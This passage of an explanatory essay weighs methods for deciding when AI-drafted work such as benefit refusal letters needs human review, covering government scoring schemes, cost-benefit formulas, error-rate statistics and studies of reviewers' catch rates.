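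A score can cover many more criteria than a two-axis matrix. Its weakness is that high points in one area can make up for low points in another. A system with the maximum on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, where no person has to make the decision. A real system would also get points in other areas, but the number it gets for its data or its project could still determine whether a person has to make the decision.

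Treasury Board staff set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Using personal data adds to the total.

One of the scoring rules can lower the level of a risky system. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that hasn't found out how its system will affect people with disabilities may score lower than one that has found a problem. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes live, which gives them a chance to fill such gaps, but any that remain may still lower the score.

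The other rule concerns safeguards, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. Another 41 questions cover these and carry up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III. Earning 62 points for safeguards would lower its risk score to about 81, or 48%, and move it to Level II, but earning 61 would leave it at Level III. Good safeguards can make errors rarer or easier to correct, but the decision still matters just as much to the person it concerns.

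If a Canadian department ran the housing benefit, whether the federal directive on automated decisions covered the refusal letter would depend on how much of the work AI had done. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive doesn't cover using AI to draft documents that don't affect anyone's legal rights or interests. It does cover using AI to recommend that an officer deny a benefit, or to summarise a client's information for an officer who will decide on eligibility. If the officer has already refused the claim and AI only words the letter, the directive probably doesn't apply, although a wrong appeal deadline in the letter could affect the applicant's rights.

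If the same system had read the file and recommended the refusal, the directive would apply even though an officer made the final decision. A score of 70 points (41%) would put the system at Level II, and 90 points (53%) would put it at Level III, where a person would have to make the decision. But in the 2023 text that duty applies to the decision to refuse, so an officer could make the decision herself and still let the letter go out without reading it.

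### A series of gates

A gate is a yes-or-no test that settles the colour by itself, so good results on other tests can't make up for failing it. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol of five gates in sequence, followed by a final check. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, and designed the protocol for whole roles as well as the tasks within them. It draws on 40 fields of information, 29 of which are used in the gates.

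The last column of the table gives the refusal letter's results, worked out from the paper's formulas with invented but plausible inputs.

| Gate | What it measures | To pass | If the task fails | Refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saving from automation | At least 15% | People keep the work | 60% |
| 2 | Loss of know-how that is hard to write down | Below 0.70 | People keep the work | 0.31 |
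| 3 | Loss of the ability to cope when systems fail | Below 0.70 | People keep the work | 0.24 |
| 4 | Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises | 0.25 |
| 5 | Loss of trust and morale | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides | 0.33 |
| Final check | Weighted average of gates 2 to 5 | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises | 0.28 |

The letter passes everything, so the result is "automate", which amounts to green.

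The Gate 4 score is a weighted average of three scores, for consequences, jurisdiction and reversal, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The letter affects a customer directly and contains sensitive data but involves no credit decision, so it scores 0.44 for consequences. One body audits the office, no law requires a person to review the letters, and regulators have not penalised anyone over similar work. After an adjustment for the United Kingdom, that gives 0.12 for jurisdiction. Bringing back human oversight later would cost €60,000, out of a maximum of €500,000, which gives 0.12 for reversal. The weights are 40%, 40% and 20% respectively, so the total is 0.25.

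The inputs for the other gates describe a letter that costs £10 to write by hand and £4 with AI. Writing it takes moderate judgement, and one case in ten is an exception. The work is well documented, and ten officers know how to do it, each with two years' experience and six months' training. If the system failed, they could go back to writing the letters themselves within two days. Applicants expect to deal with a person.

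The letter passes so easily because the protocol mainly measures what an organisation loses when it stops using people. None of the 29 fields records how often the AI system is wrong or whether anyone would notice. "Reversal" is the cost of restoring human oversight, not of correcting a wrong letter. The harm from an error counts only as part of gate 2, where changing it from "high" to "critical" raises the letter's score from 0.31 to 0.36.

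Even a legal duty of human review might not change the result, because it would raise the letter's score at gate 4 only from 0.25 to 0.41, still far below 0.70. Each of the protocol's gates has a weighted score and a pass mark, so points within a gate can still offset one another, as they do in Canada's questionnaire.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights for financial services by consensus within their lab, and warn that public administration would need its own weights. They have no validation results yet. They also recognise that an institution could adjust the settings to justify a cost-cutting decision it had already made, so they want a named person to sign off on every change.

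The gates work better in one of their own examples, triage of production incidents, which means deciding what to do first when a company's systems break down. Triage scores only 0.08 for know-how, but it has no manual fallback, can tolerate just an hour's interruption and has five automated systems depending on it. It therefore scores 0.82 at gate 3, so people keep the work. A weighted average would have let triage pass the final check, because even scores just under 0.70 at both remaining gates would have brought the average to only about 0.54.

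The order of the gates matters too, because the protocol stops at the first failure. In the paper's examples, a loan-approval role in the United Kingdom fails gate 4 with a value of 0.85, and an adviser in a bank branch fails gate 5 with 0.90. If one employee did both jobs, the protocol would stop at gate 4 and let AI do the work under supervision, although failing gate 5 would have left the decision with a person. An institution can avoid this by running every gate and applying the strictest result. It should also interpret a failure at gate 1 differently from the others. A task that would save only 10% stays with people because automating it isn't worthwhile, not because it would be dangerous for AI to do it.

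The paper also partly addresses the worry that a job can become risky through a series of tasks that each look harmless. It measures the share of a process's working time that automated tasks take up and issues a warning when that share reaches 80%. If all five equally long steps of a loan application are automatic, the share is 100% and the warning applies. The warning doesn't apply if regulation requires a person at one step, even though the other four still make up 80%.

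### Choosing between the results

| Method | What happens to the refusal letter | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's matrix | High severity, low probability | Yellow, if the office judges that review is needed |
| Canada's score, AI only words the letter | Probably outside the directive | None |
| Canada's score, AI also recommends refusal | Level II or III, depending on the points | No duty to read the letter at either level in the 2023 text |
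| *When Not to Automate* | Passes all the gates | Green |

The results differ because Singapore's matrix considers harm to the applicant, Canada's score considers the system behind an official decision, and the bank's gates mostly consider the organisation. Only the matrix leads an officer to compare the letter with the file, and only if someone present realises how much the deadline matters.

An office could reach that result more reliably with its own gate. If a letter states a deadline, or a legal reason for a decision, that the recipient will rely on, a named officer checks it. Every such letter is yellow, however rarely the system makes a mistake. This avoids the fault that Cox found because nobody has to estimate a probability or rank one task against another.

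Gates with numerical pass marks don't avoid the fault so easily. In the Santander protocol, a role that scores 0.59 on all four risks passes, while one that scores 0.71 for know-how and zero for the other three stays with people. This resembles the odd result with the matrix, and it makes sense only if losing know-how is so serious that low risks elsewhere can't make up for it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues believe it is, because they regard the loss as irreversible.

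Gates therefore suit criteria that an institution won't trade off against others, such as effect on a person's rights and sensitivity. A low error rate doesn't justify putting a claimant's medical history into an unapproved chatbot, for example. Stakes, probability, reversibility and detectability vary by degree, so people can weigh them against one another in a discussion, with or without a matrix. Too many gates would make the scheme clumsy. The office's gate for letters also applies to a reminder to return a library book by Friday, which somebody would have to check as carefully as a refusal.

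## When review is worth its cost

Under the housing benefit office's gate, a letter is yellow if the recipient will rely on a deadline in it. No such gate applies to most tasks, so the office has to work out whether a review would prevent more harm than it costs. It needs four numbers: *p*, the chance that an output is wrong; *L*, the average loss if somebody uses a wrong output; *c*, the cost of one review; and *d*, the catch rate, or the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects.

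Suppose AI drafts 1,000 award letters, which tell claimants how much benefit they will get, and makes a mistake in 2% of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes corrects 12 of the 20 wrong letters. If each wrong letter sent costs £400, she prevents £4,800 of losses. Her work costs £3 a letter, or £3,000 in total, so it is worth paying for. The other eight wrong letters still go out and cost £3,200.

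For a single letter, the reviewer prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

and the expected loss that remains is p × (1 − d) × L.

### A worked example

The office also has to compare both ways of using AI with not using it. All figures here are illustrative. An AI draft costs £0.50. An officer writing without AI costs £12 per letter and makes a mistake in 1% of letters.

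For an award letter, an unreviewed AI draft costs £0.50 plus an expected loss of £8 (2% of £400), or £8.50. With review, the office pays £3.50 for the draft and the check, and the expected loss falls to £3.20, for a total of £6.70. Writing the letter by hand costs £12 plus an expected loss of £4, or £16. AI with review is cheapest, so the task is yellow.

The office also writes to landlords to say whether it will cover a tenant's arrears. A mistake in one of these letters costs £4,000 on average, because some tenants lose their homes. The table gives the totals for both types of letter, with a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes and with one who catches 30%.

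| Arrangement | Award letter, d = 0.6 | Award letter, d = 0.3 | Arrears letter, d = 0.6 | Arrears letter, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without review | £8.50 | £8.50 | £80.50 | £80.50 |
| AI with review | £6.70 | £9.10 | £35.50 | £59.50 |
| By hand | £16.00 | £16.00 | £52.00 | £52.00 |
| Cheapest colour | Yellow | Green | Yellow | Red |

With the better reviewer, both letters are yellow. With the worse one, the award letter becomes green because her review costs £3 and prevents only £2.40 of losses. The arrears letter becomes red because 1.4% of letters would still be wrong after she had read them, compared with 1% of those written by hand. If a reviewer catches few mistakes, it therefore makes sense to drop review when mistakes are cheap and to drop AI when they are expensive. At d = 0.3, yellow is the cheapest colour only if a mistake costs between £500 and about £2,100. At d =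 0.6, it is the cheapest whenever a mistake costs more than £250.

The office can also pay for a more careful review. Suppose a skim costs £1 and catches 20% of mistakes, the ordinary check costs £3 and catches 60%, and a thorough check against the whole file costs £6 and catches 75%. For the award letter, the ordinary check still has the lowest total cost, at £6.70, compared with £7.90 for the skim and £8.50 for the thorough check. For the arrears letter, the thorough check lowers the total to £26.50. The claims officer in The Business Times, who has 20 seconds for each recommendation, skims every case, whatever a mistake would cost.

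All this depends on the catch rate, which offices seldom measure and tend to overestimate.

### Chow's rule

An early version of this calculation is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that classify things, such as printed characters. The rule determines when a machine should pass a case on, typically to a person, instead of answering. Chow counted an error as a loss of 1 and passing the case on as a smaller loss, c. The machine's expected loss from answering is the chance that its best guess is wrong, so it should answer only if that chance is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers if it is more than 80% sure, whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

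Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives the case gets it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. In the office, that would mean a catch rate of 100%, and reviewing award letters would pay whenever p was above 0.75% (£3 divided by £400). At a catch rate of 60%, the threshold rises to 1.25%. Researchers on "learning to defer" now study the more general problem, in which the expert can be wrong too, and still use Chow's rule as a reference point. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), for example, includes a proof relating its method to the rule.

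Chow applied his rule to each case rather than to a whole category, and an office can save money by doing the same. Suppose half the award letters concern people with one steady job, and AI gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other half concern people with irregular earnings, and it gets 3.5% wrong. The average error rate is still 2%. Reviewing every letter costs £6.70 on average, but reviewing only those about irregular earnings costs £5.80, because the error rate for the steady-job letters is below the 1.25% threshold. The office has then effectively split one yellow task into a green one and a yellow one.

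The probabilities are hard to know. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the exact knowledge required by Chow's rule as impossible to have in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. An office might also want separate thresholds because the two possible mistakes in an award letter cause different harm. A claimant may have to repay money if her letter overstates her benefit, but may go without food if it understates it.

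### What the formula leaves out

Review takes time as well as money. In the worked example, review saves £1.80 on each award letter. If letters wait three days for a reviewer, and the wait costs claimants more than £1.80 on average, the office would do better to send them without review.

Reviewers also introduce mistakes into correct letters. A reviewer who remembers last year's rent limits may change a figure that was right. If she does this to only 0.5% of the correct letters, with each mistake costing £400, the expected loss is £1.96 a letter. The benefit of her review then falls from £4.80 to £2.84 a letter, less than the £3 the office pays for it. An office that counts the mistakes its reviewers find, but not the ones they introduce, will overestimate the value of review.

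L depends on whose losses the office counts. Correcting a wrong award letter may cost the office only £40, while the claimant bears the other £360. With L at £40, an unreviewed letter costs £1.30 and a reviewed one £3.82, so the task will look green even to an honest manager who works from the office's own budget.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A loss of £400 for each of 20 claimants has the same average as a loss of £8,000 for one of them and nothing for the rest, but the person who loses £8,000 may lose their home. The office can put a higher value on such losses, or it can use a gate instead of the calculation. Some work stays with people for reasons unrelated to losses from mistakes, and no value of L can account for those reasons.

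### Errors in a series of steps

An error rate that is tolerable for one task may be too high for ten in a row. Suppose AI takes a claim through ten steps, from reading the payslips to wording the letter, and makes a mistake 2% of the time at each step. If the mistakes are independent, about 82% of claims (0.98^10) will have no errors and the other 18% will have at least one.

The office could have someone check after every step, which takes ten checks and costs £30, or only at the end, which costs £3. Checking every step can be worth the extra money because a mistake is often easier to see where it happens. Once AI has misread a payslip, every later figure is consistent with the wrong one, so a reviewer who sees only the letter has no reason to suspect a mistake. If she catches 30% of mistakes at the end, while checks at each step catch 90%, then 12.8% of claims go out wrong with the single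 check and 2% with the ten. If the reviewer catches 60% either way, the intermediate checks don't seem worth paying for, since 7.7% of claims still contain an error after ten checks and 7.3% after one final check.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) base a theory of which work goes to AI on what a firm saves by checking only once, at the end. In their model, a firm can give AI an unbroken run of steps, called a chain. A worker checks only the last output, and if it is wrong, AI repeats the whole chain. For example, a data scientist might define a business question herself, then have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report. She would check the report before presenting it, without separately reviewing the data or the analysis.

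They give an example with three steps, measured in units of a worker's time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step alone, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, so the worker has to prompt and check it almost four times on average. But each attempt takes only 4 units, so the total is 15.6. The second step goes to AI, even though a person would do it better and using fewer units, because giving that step to a person would lose the saving on the first.

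On this view, human work belongs at the end of a chain of steps, and at any step that AI does badly and that has no reliable step next to it. The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two of four steps suit AI. When these alternate with the other two, people do all four steps, which takes 28 units. When the two that suit AI are adjacent, the four steps take about 24.

Demirer and colleagues assume, however, that the worker catches every failure. This matters for the three-step chain because about three attempts in four are wrong. If she caught only 60% of the failures and accepted the rest, 54% of the finished work would be wrong, compared with about 4% if AI did only the third step. Their model also minimises working time and leaves out the harm a wrong result does. For a housing benefit office, a chain that long would be worth using only if mistakes in the final output were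 obvious.

The theory describes what firms are doing. Demirer and colleagues combined data on which tasks people use AI for with the order of steps in documented business processes. They found that the steps AI carries out are adjacent far more often than they would be by chance, and that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. An office that colours each task separately should therefore expect staff to give AI several tasks in a row and stop checking the intermediate ones.

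### Paying for a better system instead

An office could also reduce the loss by lowering p. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this soon becomes too expensive, because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should therefore stop improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave people the part of the work that AI can't do reliably. They call this partial automation and expect it to last, because near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as good accuracy.

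The researchers tested the idea on computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurately each task must be done. For a single firm, automation was worth its cost for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for tasks computer vision could affect. Most of the saving came from partial automation.

The 11% depends heavily on scale. Suppose a supplier offers the housing office a version that cuts the error rate on award letters from 2% to 1% for £50,000 a year. With review in place, that saves £1.60 a letter. An office that sends 10,000 letters a year would save £16,000 and should refuse, but a service that sends 100,000 would save £160,000 and should accept. Li and colleagues find that the share worth automating rises sharply when many firms use one system and split the cost of developing it. Offices that use a general-purpose chatbot already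 share that cost with other users, so the figure for a single firm is probably too low for their letters.

Li and colleagues advise giving people the cases that remain uncertain, as Chow did, while Demirer and colleagues advise having the worker check the final output of a chain. An office can do both if it can tell which cases are uncertain before they enter the chain.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to find the budget above which people get better results than AI for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its test, which used a public contest to train a small language model faster. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, an estimate METR regards as very uncertain. The budget below which AI did better than people ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models tested. Newer models have since replaced these six,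 but the results resemble partial automation, in which AI makes the cheap improvements and people make the expensive ones.

### Why nobody can guess the error rate

When an official has no figure for p, how hard the task looks may be a poor guide. The best-known evidence for this is a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

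Some of the consultants had to develop and market a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the job's 18 parts than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Others had to solve a business case by combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

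Inventing a product and solving the business case were both ordinary consulting jobs, and inventing a product may well look harder for a machine. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard can fall on either side of it. In the worked example's terms, the business case was red, because professionals were wrong more often with AI (at least 29% of the time) than without it (15.5%). The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks were.

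The frontier is still jagged several generations after GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often AI agents finish its own researchers' tasks without help. They succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring a training run, 35% at starting one and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Someone outside the field would hardly guess that starting a training run is so much harder for an agent than monitoring one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

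Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Some of that change may come from the choice of tasks, since OpenAI warns that staff may hand over different work as agents get better, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the figures. Similarly, if housing officers start giving AI the awkward claims as well, p will rise even though the system hasn't changed.

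Published test scores are no substitute for the office's own figures either. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Award letters need a far higher success rate than that. The result also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the treatment of human completion times hardly affects the rate of improvement, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

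The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons from tests with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the test horizons were more than 30 times as long. He attributes the difference to the tests' use of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real jobs. The gap could be smaller for an office's letters, which may be less messy than AI research, but the office can find out only by checking them.

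### When review can stop

While a task is yellow, its reviews provide evidence about the error rate. Suppose a reviewer who catches every error reads 300 letters and finds none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct letters in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n reviews without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

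Real reviewers miss some errors, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the error rate p is low. If reviewers catch a share d of errors, the upper bound on p after n clean reviews becomes 3/(n × d). At d = 0.6, 300 clean reviews show only that p is below about 1.7%. Review of award letters is no longer worth its cost when p falls below 1.25%, so the office needs 400 clean reviews to justify stopping.

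The number of clean reviews needed, n, does not depend on the catch rate, d. Setting 3/(n × d) equal to c/(d × L), the error rate below which review costs more than it saves, gives n = 3 × L/c. A careless reviewer's clean record is weaker evidence that errors are rare, but her review also catches fewer errors, and the two effects cancel. For arrears letters, where a mistake costs ten times as much, n is 4,000.

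That shortcut compares AI with and without review, but leaves out the option of not using AI. If a reviewer catches 10% of mistakes, 400 clean reviews show only that p is below 7.5%. The office would lose little by dropping such a poor check, but it might do better to drop the AI, because once p is above about 3.9%, writing award letters by hand is cheaper than sending unreviewed drafts. An office should therefore have a fair idea of its reviewers' catch rate before it makes a task green.

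The office should also decide the number of reviews in advance. If AI gets 2% of letters wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the chance of reviewing 400 letters in a row without finding an error is less than 1%. But staff who restart the count after every error will eventually get such a run. It is better to count the error and review more letters. With one error found, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the office needs roughly 630 reviews in all.

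The letters in the count have to resemble future ones. If only five of the 400 concerned self-employed people, the office has learned almost nothing about such letters, and they should stay yellow. If benefit rates change in April, a clean record from January to March doesn't show that AI will use the new rates.

After the office stops reviewing every letter, checking a sample can show whether the error rate, p, has gone up again, but slowly. Suppose the office sends 200 award letters a week and checks ten. If the error rate jumps to 5%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will take more than three weeks on average to find the first one. By then, about 33 claimants will have received a wrong letter.

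### When the model changes

The count of error-free results restarts with each new version of the model, because the earlier results came from the old version. Office staff may not know that the supplier has switched versions, so the contract should require the supplier to tell them.

New model versions arrive quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress is less even on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and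 models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The pace may be increasing. Earlier in November METR reported on eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's own index of tests as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report.

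An office that sends 100 award letters a month needs four months to collect 400 clean reviews, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then. At 100 arrears letters a month, it would need more than three years to collect the 4,000 needed for that letter. Live reviews alone will probably never provide enough evidence to make the arrears letter green.

An office can measure the error rate, p, of each new version of its AI tool faster by running that version on old files. The office already knows the right answers in those cases, so a clerk can compare the new drafts with them and catch almost every error. At that catch rate, 240 award letters without an error are enough to show that p is below 1.25%, and she can check them in a few days. Offices that do the same kind of work can also pool their results if they use the same version in the same way.

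Starting again from zero makes sense even though newer models are usually better, because a new version can be better on average and worse at one thing, such as reading handwritten payslips. The old record does count for something, and an office that has seen five versions in a row improve on its letters can reasonably expect the sixth to do so. But the office has no good way to decide how much of that record to carry over, and testing 240 old letters takes little enough work that it doesn't have to decide.

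The test can also move a task out of red. With the reviewer who catches 30% of mistakes, writing the arrears letter by hand was cheapest, at £52. If a new version of the AI halves the error rate to 1%, the reviewed letter costs £31.50, so the task becomes yellow even though the reviewer is no better.

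## What human reviewers catch

The catch rates of 60% and 30% in the worked example were only illustrations. In recent experiments, doctors checking AI replies to patients caught about a third of the wrong ones, and programmers checking AI code fixed 39% of its hidden defects. An office that hasn't measured its own reviewers should plan for a catch rate closer to 30% than to 100%.

### Measured catch rates

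A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient does much the same work as an officer who checks a refusal letter. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it. On average, they missed 66.6% of the drafts with errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

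Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an AI coding agent and six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct. The programmers readily found defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

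Whether a reviewer catches an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the kind of reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to compare greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, with the tables in company reports. Participants caught most of the figures with a wrong digit but far fewer of those that broke a rule, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

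In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. The housing officer's position is harder, because she usually sees the draft before she has formed a view.

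| Study | Reviewers | What they checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PcMED Project | 20 physicians | AI replies to patients | 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Code with silent defects | 39% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 people online | Figures with a wrong digit | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | The same people | Figures from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | The same people | Figures that broke a rule | 31% |
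| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Wrong answers, after answering correctly themselves | 65% |

An officer checking against a payslip would probably notice that AI had turned £310 into £810. She is more likely to miss a payment that AI copied correctly but should have left out because the rules don't count it as income. The programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task, so a single average for "checking code" would be misleading.

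Errors of omission may be the hardest to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were passages he had deleted. People seem to have the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of dictation tools in health care, notes that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot because they have to recognise what isn't there. If a refusal letter gives the wrong appeal deadline, the officer has a date to check, but nothing in the letter prompts her to notice that the right of appeal has been left out.

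AI can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of them when it could look things up. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%. This suggests that more than half of its warnings were wrong, so someone still has to look up every citation it flags.

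### Whether a person and AI do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. When AI was better, adding a person usually made things worse. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when AI has got it wrong.

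Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that involve making a decision, and a small gain, possibly due to chance, in tasks that involve creating something. A reviewer who accepts or rejects a drafted letter is making a decision, so the finding of losses probably applies to her, even though drafting the letter is creative work.

Later trials have mostly involved doctors, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either of the two later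 trials.

The study by Chanda and colleagues fits this pattern. With AI, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the paper's counts imply that the AI's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all of them.

These trials are stronger evidence for giving professionals AI than for the idea that a professional's review makes AI's work safer. The housing office should check what information its reviewer has that the system lacks. If she has the claimant's file and the system had only a summary, she can improve a draft even if the system writes better letters than she does.

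### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-known reason reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

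Training in AI doesn't seem to stop people from relying on its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%.

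Reviewers sometimes agree with an AI's wrong answer because the case is hard and they would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, about 56% of first diagnoses matched it among doctors who could see it, compared with about 39% among doctors who couldn't, and the difference could have been chance.

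The bias may also be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. Of 13 studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the four that found no bias all used experts on tasks like those they do at work. In an endocrinology experiment, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. These findings are a fair objection to experiments with online participants, but the physicians in Biro's study were checking ordinary messages from patients and still missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts.

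Reviewers can also run out of time, whatever they think of AI. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the gap overstates the benefit of looking longer. Still, the claims officer in The Business Times has 20 seconds, while clinicians in one simulation needed 4.5 minutes to edit a single AI note, according to *For the record*.

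People also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people search for tools in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. This is worrying for an office whose AI gets 2% of letters wrong, because experiments on AI use much higher error rates. Biro's physicians saw four errors in 18 drafts, so even their low catch rate may be higher than a housing officer's would be in routine work.

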